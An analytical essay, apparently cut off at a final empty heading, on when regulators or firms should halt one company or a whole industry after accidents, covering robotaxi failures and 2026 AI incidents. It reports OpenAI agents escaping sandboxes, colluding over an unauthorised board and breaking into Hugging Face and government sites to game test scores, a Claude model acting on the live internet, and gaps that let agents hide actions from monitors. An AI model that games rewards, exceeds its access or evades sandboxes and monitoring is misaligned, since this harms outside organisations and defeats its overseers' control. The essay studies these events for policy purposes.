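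Suppose a halt would cost a company $100 million, and fully reporting an incident to the regulator carries a 50% chance of one. Full reporting then has an expected cost of $50 million. If the company hides the worst part and the regulator finds out, the halt is certain and lasts twice as long, costing $200 million. Hiding it is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If concealment did not lengthen the halt, that threshold would be 50%.

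Cruise was unlikely to keep the details of its crash secret, because it happened on a busy street, the victim survived, and other agencies had seen the video. When a car nearly hits someone on an empty road at night, no one else sees it, and the company may hold the only record. Punishing concealment therefore works best for serious public accidents, which regulators would probably hear about anyway, and worst for near misses.

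The penalty for concealment also has to be large compared with the cost of a halt. Cruise's fines from the federal road safety regulator, federal prosecutors and the utilities commission totaled about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a business that had cost billions. Other companies had more reason to fear losing their permits indefinitely.

Uber's treatment gave companies more encouragement to disclose than Cruise's did. Uber gave the NTSB its data, met investigators while they were still working, published a voluntary safety report, and was back on the road in nine months. The comparison is loose, because Uber returned only to a one-mile loop and its conduct had contributed to a death, but it is still an example of cooperation followed by a restart. If rivals learned from Cruise to say less, it would be hard to observe, because unreported incidents can't be counted.

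To reduce reliance on voluntary disclosure, the NTSB asked the federal regulator to require safety self-assessments from everyone testing on public roads and to evaluate them. When every company has to file the same report, filing one does not single out any company as dangerous.

### China's permit freeze

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some were on elevated roads, and Gioino reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Local police said a system fault was the likely cause.

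Chinese authorities reportedly responded with both nationwide and single-operator measures. Three ministries met on 14 April and officially ordered a nationwide campaign of self-inspection, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the government had also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars across the country. The same people said that Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended during an investigation, according to the Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

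The ministries did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Later events fit Bloomberg's account. In July, Bloomberg reported that some cities were issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June (The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, 2026). On 21 July, Momenta, a Chinese driverless-car company, announced a permit to test in Shenzhen (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026).

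The industry-wide freeze barred companies from adding cars, starting new test projects or entering new cities, but their existing cars kept carrying passengers. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were running normally. The NRC imposed a similar freeze in 1979, when it stopped licensing new reactors but let most existing ones run.

A freeze on growth doesn't fix a fault already present in cars on the road, but it can limit the harm from the next failure, because the damage depends on how many cars stop at once. A hundred stalled cars blocked parts of Wuhan, and a thousand might keep ambulances from getting through. There was also some reason to think other fleets were vulnerable. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) pointed to a similar but less dramatic outage at Waymo in San Francisco.

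The freeze also kept rivals from benefiting much. Baidu's passengers in Wuhan had lost their service, but no other company could add cars to replace it. Baidu, the largest operator, kept its fleets in more than a dozen other cities, while smaller companies that needed to expand had to wait. Pony AI and WeRide were not yet profitable and had to keep investing. Investors do not seem to have thought the delay would cost these two companies much, since their shares fell by less than Baidu's 3.9% when the news came out.

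Baidu may have returned to the road before its rivals could expand again. Wuhan residents posted videos of its cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers, about two weeks before Momenta announced its permit. If those videos show a real restart, companies that had no part in the failure waited at least as long as Baidu, which caused it. In October Xpeng, an electric-car maker, won permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

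Chinese regulators had already frozen permits for several months in 2024, to calm people in Wuhan who protested that Baidu's robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A permit freeze is easy to impose because it doesn't take a working service away from passengers, which also makes it tempting to use when safety is not the problem.

The freeze did not make Baidu's failure easier to learn from, at least in public. By late July neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause. The ministries had told local authorities to carry out the reviews, but unless investigators shared the details privately, officials in other cities were looking for a fault without knowing what it was.

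## The AI incidents of 2026 and who stopped

Arizona could suspend Uber's tests and California could suspend Cruise's because states control their own roads. No American agency licenses the training of AI models. When AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026, the companies that built them decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again.

The systems were AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, often by writing and running code. Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a reward for whatever scores well. Agents run code during RL and tests of their abilities, so developers keep them in sandboxes, computing environments that should have no connection to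 the internet or the company's other systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using a set of scored tasks called ExploitGym. According to Business Standard, the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to find the limit of the models' abilities. The models reached the internet and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

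OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse how the agents had behaved. METR measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

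The first accounts differed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In both versions the agents were pursuing a better score, and neither suggests that they meant Hugging Face any harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. OpenAI could not have halted itself for the first week because it didn't know it had had an accident, whereas everyone knew at once whose rig had exploded in the Gulf.

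OpenAI could have known sooner. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Both articles draw on OpenAI's own account, a technical report published on 26 August. Babcock & Wilcox also had a warning before Three Mile Island, but its problem was getting that warning to its customers, whereas OpenAI's warnings concerned its own systems.

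The outside investigators could say little about those months because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report covers the week of the attack, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for how the behaviour developed. The NTSB traced the 1979 DC-10 crash to maintenance done eight weeks earlier, which it could not have done if American Airlines had limited the investigation to the week of the crash.

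METR had asked for something closer to the NTSB's approach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported METR's late-July proposal that AI companies log every such incident and investigate the worst ones for causes in training. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigations.

### Other companies' incidents

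Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days after OpenAI. A review of its tests had found three cases in which its Claude models reached the live internet and got into the working systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests went back to April, so at least one breach may have gone unnoticed for months.

OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted Anthropic's review, or at least sped up its publication. If so, it led another operator to look for the same fault, as the Davis-Besse incident should have done in 1977.

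At about the same time, Anthropic reported a further incident, in which its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model at first treated its surroundings as a simulation and kept doing so after it saw evidence that it was on the live internet.

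More incidents became public in September. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal government websites (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At the Department of Education, they found and used access keys meant for developers, though they gathered only public data. In another case, agents found public information on a Securities and Exchange Commission site and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

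By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number is hard to interpret because reposting a public document is much less serious than breaking into a company. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a company with a short list may not have looked. Condon notes that several other AI companies had made disclosures by then, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers.

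### What OpenAI stopped after July

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on any research task that let them execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the tasks one at a time to decide which could resume. The CDC released its laboratories from the shipping ban in much the same way in 2014.

OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the pause on 18 August but gives no dates for it. Condon places it in July, and Nolan in August. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August.

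Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research". A halt within one company can therefore be partial. This one covered the kind of work that had caused the accident, including the largest upcoming run of that kind.

Part of the slowdown had a different reason. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The fear about Astra concerned *L*, the loss if an agent got out. Astra had played no part in the July break-in, but OpenAI stopped any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's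 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over its hacking ability.

OpenAI set its own restart conditions. It isolated research tasks so that a single failure would not give an agent unauthorised access to the internet. It also extended its monitoring from only the runs it considered riskiest to all RL training and testing in which its stronger models used tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

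OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident and described it in *Path to Astra* (2026). The test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

That difference is too large to ignore, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided that the result was good enough. The test also resembled the July incident, which OpenAI had already studied closely, so it is better evidence that Astra would not repeat that incident than that it would behave well in a different situation.

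### What Anthropic stopped

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had also stopped its riskier RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises) and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. Its restart depended on new safeguards similar to OpenAI's. One scans a model's actions as it works, blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also began blocking most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

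Both companies announced their training pauses after the main part of each pause was over, so a rival could not have stopped at the same time. Outsiders also could not check that training had stopped, though Anthropic did ask METR to review its incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group working on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions".

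### The September escape

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another of its agents got onto the internet. The agent was in RL training, on a task that involved identifying a person from clues in a blog post, and was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried to work around the tool. It guessed that the question came from a known benchmark and looked through the stored files for the answer. It also found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

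The August safeguards should have prevented this. When OpenAI argued that the training was safe, it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, and by 25 September it had paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. This pause was wider than the first. OpenAI would restart once it had confirmed the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. That last detail is worrying because it suggests developers can't rely on better-designed rewards alone to get rid of the problem.

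Training resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access. OpenAI counted the pause as 11 days, starting from the escape, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. According to IANS, OpenAI stopped one run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards. If it decided on the day the wider pause was announced, that pause lasted about six days.

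During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems. It then said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than having found no route.

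When a search finds several new faults, those can be fixed, but others may remain. A mechanic who finds four cracked bolts in a wing would normally look again before the aircraft flew. On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

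Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Fixing a sandbox cannot solve that problem, so the resumption of training on 1 October did not settle when, or whether, the model would be released.

### How far the cause was shared

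An agent can do what OpenAI's did in July only if its model will break rules for a better score, its sandbox has a gap, and monitoring misses the escape or catches it too late. The case for stopping other developers depends on how many of these conditions they share.

AI developers probably share the cause of these incidents. Redwood described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem. Other developers also train with RL, and METR's dozens of incidents came from all the major developers.

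Sandbox gaps differ more between companies, but there is little reason to think other companies have fewer than OpenAI. OpenAI's agents broke out of its research environment again after the company had spent two months strengthening it. A developer that has not done this work, or has done it only once, is unlikely to be safer. Some gaps affect everyone who uses the same software. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's maintainers released corrected versions. Other developers could fix this flaw by installing an update, without stopping any training.

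The part of the failure that seems most specific to OpenAI is that it left some research runs unmonitored. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. But any developer that wants to find the limit of a model's hacking ability has to test it with some safeguards off, so other companies run the same kind of test.

How much a company's failure to find gaps in its sandboxes should reassure others depends on how good its search was. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 90% chance that a rival's models would try to escape for a better score, and a 50% chance that its sandboxes have a gap the models could use. The chance of both, *q*, is 45%. The rival then searches for gaps and finds none. If its search would catch a gap 80% of the time, *q* falls to 15%, but if it would catch one only 20% of the time, *q* is still 40%. OpenAI's experience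 between August and September suggests that developers should not assume their own searches are close to the 80% case.

A shared testing contractor would have made the affected class much easier to define. The contractor mentioned was Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. According to Dubach's personal blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK AISI were separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The AISI also ran the test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved, so both companies have had incidents involving the same tester.

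If the testers had set up their environments badly, every developer should halt tests run through them but could continue training. The danger would extend to all the testers' customers, as with ValuJet's contractor SabreTech. But leading developers send their models to the same few testers, so some overlap in testers would occur even if the testers were blameless. A contractor's mistake also cannot explain the July break-in or the September escape, because both began in OpenAI's own research environment.

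### What rivals did, and what stopping cost

No developer is known to have stopped training because OpenAI had. Anthropic paused after incidents of its own. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. It restricted access to the model at first.

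Google's announcement does not show that it took advantage of a competitor's halt. Companies train and test such models for months, so Google must have done most of the training before 20 September. Had every developer stopped training for the same 11 days, Google could probably still have announced the model on the same date. A short training halt affects models released later, when its effect is hard to separate from everything else that affects a release.

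In August, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

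The company has not given a figure for any of this. The available numbers are small for a business of its size. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. That expense is permanent and probably matters more than the cost of the investigation.

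The effect of lost time is harder to estimate. If some measure of the best models' ability doubles every four months, a company that makes no progress for 11 days will be about 6% behind where it would have been, and one that makes no progress for six weeks will be about 21% behind. These figures are probably too high for pauses like OpenAI's, because researchers kept working and customers kept using the existing models.

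OpenAI also has a reason to stress the cost, because it is arguing for common rules that would bind its rivals. Investors seem to have been relaxed about pauses in general. Anthropic stopped some training for several weeks in the summer, and Asianet Newsable still described the company's autumn stock market flotation as a "blockbuster". This is weak evidence, as investors may have expected Anthropic to do well anyway, but the pause did not ruin Anthropic the way Cruise's suspension helped to ruin Cruise.

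### What governments did

No government ordered a developer to stop training. Semafor reported that President Trump floated further controls on AI development in late July, after the Hugging Face break-in. By late September, after he and China's president, Xi Jinping, met and agreed to share information on AI dangers, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He argued that the people calling for limits wanted to stop American progress because the country was ahead of China.

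On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. The companies signed voluntarily, and no court can enforce it. The accord might improve how companies look for faults, but it gives nobody the power to order an industry-wide halt, as Salazar did in the Gulf.

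The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The inquiry was industry-wide, but it was not a response to the break-in. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Companies can also keep training during an inquiry.

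California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. The state's attorney general cited the July break-in among other claims. Like the federal government's suspension of BP from new contracts in 2012, the suit targets one company and came well after the accident. It can make the next training run safer only if the state wins or OpenAI changes its practices to settle.

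The suit may also make other companies disclose less. OpenAI published a 37-page account of its failure, including the warnings it had missed, and three months later the state was using the incident against it. The allegation that OpenAI acted knowingly is hard to separate from its admission that it had warnings. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents, which should limit how much they can hide. But a developer will often be the only one who knows that an agent got out, and it has to judge whether the incident was serious, so reporting still depends heavily on the company's honesty.

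### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had caused the delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his main reason, which was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Business Standard reported that Amodei explicitly said the company had not had a security incident and had no credible concern that one had occurred.

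The delay applies to pretraining, whereas the summer's pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic applied to RL and testing, the work in which agents escaped. Pretraining comes earlier and does not involve an agent running code, so delaying it does little to prevent an escape in the next few weeks. It postpones a more capable model, which helps only if Anthropic's security and alignment work has improved more by the time that model exists than it otherwise would have.

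In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He instead proposes legislation to slow development. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. They could in principle confirm that a delay was real, which no outsider could do for the pauses in the summer.

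Anthropic added a second measure, which it called an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The delay is meant to slow the rate at which AI systems help build their successors. Two weeks is short compared with the months it takes to develop a model, and the rule binds only Anthropic. Altman and Brockman published their call for common limits the same day but did not announce a delay at OpenAI.

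## Proposals to stop or slow every AI developer, and the objections

By November 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted limits that would bind their rivals as well as their own companies, and some legislators and campaigners wanted much stricter ones. Salazar's drilling moratorium followed an accident, but most of these proposals would put a standing limit on every developer, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

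### Whom each proposal would bind

The essay in which Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay gave five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that they would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model, started using one internally or released one, and publicly report serious incidents. A government agency or government-approved third party would test and audit their models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A model much more capable than earlier ones could not be used to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and the agency could extend the wait. The authorities could block the training or release of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

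Under these principles, an incident at one company would not automatically stop the others. The waiting period would bind every frontier developer all the time, and the power to block a model would normally affect only one company. In response to an incident, a regulator could choose to require stronger safeguards at that level of capability. Any developer without them would have to stop, which would amount to a class-wide halt.

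Earlier in the year, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used the FAA as a template and called for a government power to block a model's deployment. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, so a power over deployment would not have covered them. The November version also covers training and internal use, where the incidents happened.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November, based on how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that did come next, so a lower score means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about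 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects more major new abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

Developers would agree not to cross a set score until they could monitor AI behaviour better, for example through a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki wants a series of such limits, each with its own milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it would start. The limit would bind only companies that signed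 up, and no other developer is known to have done so.

Only a model's score would trigger Pachocki's halt, and the score would have been a poor guide to the incidents of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog thezvi, that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason. Like Anthropic's six-week delay, a limit on pretraining would have missed the stage at which agents escaped, though it might postpone more dangerous models.

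The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) says it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The summer's incidents helped prompt the bill, but the pause would also cover developers with clean records. No developer could end it by improving its own safety, because it would last until the government wrote the rules. That can take a long time, as deepwater drillers and virus researchers found.

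A treaty would reach beyond the United States, and neither of the two described here would need an accident to trigger it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers one between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. Better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap, so it would slow development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further with its "Plan A". *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the plan: the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

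The effort closest to an industry-wide halt after an accident is a lawsuit. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the Hugging Face break-in among other incidents, so OpenAI's accident is part of their case for stopping the other four companies as well.

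In September, Florida's attorney general sought a single-operator halt, asking a judge to bar OpenAI alone from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. An OpenAI spokesman replied that policy should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". A company facing a halt has an obvious interest in having its competitors halted too, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

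### Similar methods, different habits

The best argument for stopping everyone is that all the developers build models in much the same way. Pachocki describes modern AI as based mostly on pretraining, a simple process that is hard to interpret, followed by techniques such as reinforcement learning. If these methods tend to produce models that break rules to get a better score, a developer cannot avoid the problem by being better managed.

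Developers may also share a weakness in their alignment tests. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models get better at noticing when someone is testing them. Companies that rely on similar tests would then all get falsely reassuring results. Similarly, in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the same inspectors checked every rig, and a clean inspection meant little for any of them.

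Shared contractors and software are a weaker reason to stop every developer, because investigators can identify the other developers that use them and fix the fault without stopping any training.

Amodei argues that the danger of building AI varies by developer, depending on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing and whether it will hold the model back. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data, and requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If such work succeeds, Anthropic's *q*, the chance that it shares the cause of someone else's accident, should fall.

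Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The fixes are also evidence of how much was wrong. Rivals that have searched less probably have more issues left, so the developer that had the accident may not be the most careless.

### Applying the rule to AI

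In an invented example, a developer that shares the cause of an accident has a 2% monthly chance (*r*) of a much worse one, which would cause a loss (*L*) of $500 billion. Stopping its frontier training costs society $3 billion a month (*c*). If the developer certainly shared the cause, the expected loss from another month of training would be 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion. The halt is therefore worthwhile when *q*, the probability that the developer shares the cause, is above $3 billion divided by $10 billion, or 30%.

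Suppose that an agent escaped because one developer misconfigured its sandbox, and investigators put the chance that a given rival made the same mistake at 10%. The expected loss from letting the rival train for another month is $1 billion, which is less than the $3 billion cost of stopping it, so it should keep training. If the agent instead escaped because a common training method had taught it to hide what it was doing, the chance that the rival has the same problem might be 60%. The expected loss would then be $6 billion a month, and the rival should stop.

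These answers depend on *L*, which nobody knows. If the loss were $5 trillion, the break-even *q* would fall to 3%, and even the sandbox mistake would justify stopping everyone. If it were $50 billion, even a *q* of 100% would give an expected loss of only $1 billion a month. Under the rule, even the company that had the accident could then carry on. The difference between the two causes changes the decision only when *L* is between $250 billion and $1.5 trillion, which is equivalent to 25,000 to 150,000 deaths at $10 million a life.

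The actual incidents were far below that. If something like the July break-in cost $100 million and were certain to happen every month, stopping one developer would still cost 30 times as much as it saved. The case for an industry-wide halt rests on the chance that the next escape will be far worse than the last. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's 10 November filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which the company said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is some evidence that *L* is very large, although companies have legal reasons to describe risks to investors in strong terms.

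The 2% figure is just as doubtful. A 2% monthly risk means a chance of more than one in five that a developer with the flaw causes a $500 billion disaster within a year. If the risk were 0.2% a month, the other figures would not justify any developer stopping. People who disagree about industry-wide halts often disagree about *r* and *L*, but a good investigation of the last accident would mostly help them estimate *q*.

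### Stopping the careful ones

A developer that has invested in safety has a fair complaint if the government stops it for a rival's mistake. Constantin reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. A uniform halt would delay a company that had moved nobody by the same number of months. Each company would then have less reason to be careful, as in Miceli's account of shared insurance.

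The reply is that all the leading developers profit from the race that makes accidents more likely. Amodei partly concedes this. He wants Anthropic to lead because a leader can pull other companies towards safer practices, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues in a post on thezvi that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and he finds even its best practices badly inadequate. Even a leading AI developer with perfectly safe laboratories gives its rivals a reason to hurry, unlike the caterers and boat owners in the Gulf, who had done nothing to make a blowout more likely.

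That seems a good reason for careful developers to bear some of the burden of a halt, but it doesn't justify stopping them for as long as careless ones. Letting them restart first would reward them for being careful.

It is hard to tell which developers are careful. Mowshowitz doubts that the law can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game, and says that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 that is separate from the policy it uses itself. He also thinks that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

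### Pausing alone

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for stopping or slowing every developer is that a developer that stops alone gives up a lot and prevents little. If five developers ran equal risks, one of them stopping would remove a fifth of the danger, and less if its customers and researchers moved to the other four. Anthropic also believes that it makes the others safer by leading, so by its own reasoning falling behind would weaken its influence. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

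The policy's condition for pausing, a significant lead, is least likely to hold when a pause would be most useful, because companies cut corners when the race is close. If American developers really are only a few months apart, the leader can nearly always say that its lead is too small.

An earlier Anthropic pledge had a similar weakness. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an issue of the newsletter Tech Trenches, says that in June the company offered to slow down only if every rival did too, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is too harsh if somebody can check compliance, since a company willing to stop only if the others do then has a reason to join them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic planned to bring governments, researchers and rivals together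 to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

As with the summer's pauses, rivals can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. In October, the company's share prospectus had listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The newsletter's author believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a delay that rivals learn about in a prospectus does little to persuade them to stop as well.

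Anthropic delayed anyway, without any rival agreeing to match it, which is some evidence against its own argument. It was able to withstand the six-week delay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although an index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. The delay did not slow Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

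Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. Amodei probably would not. He calls a pause undesirable partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would still apply if China stopped too. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build AI safely.

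### Who gains from a common halt

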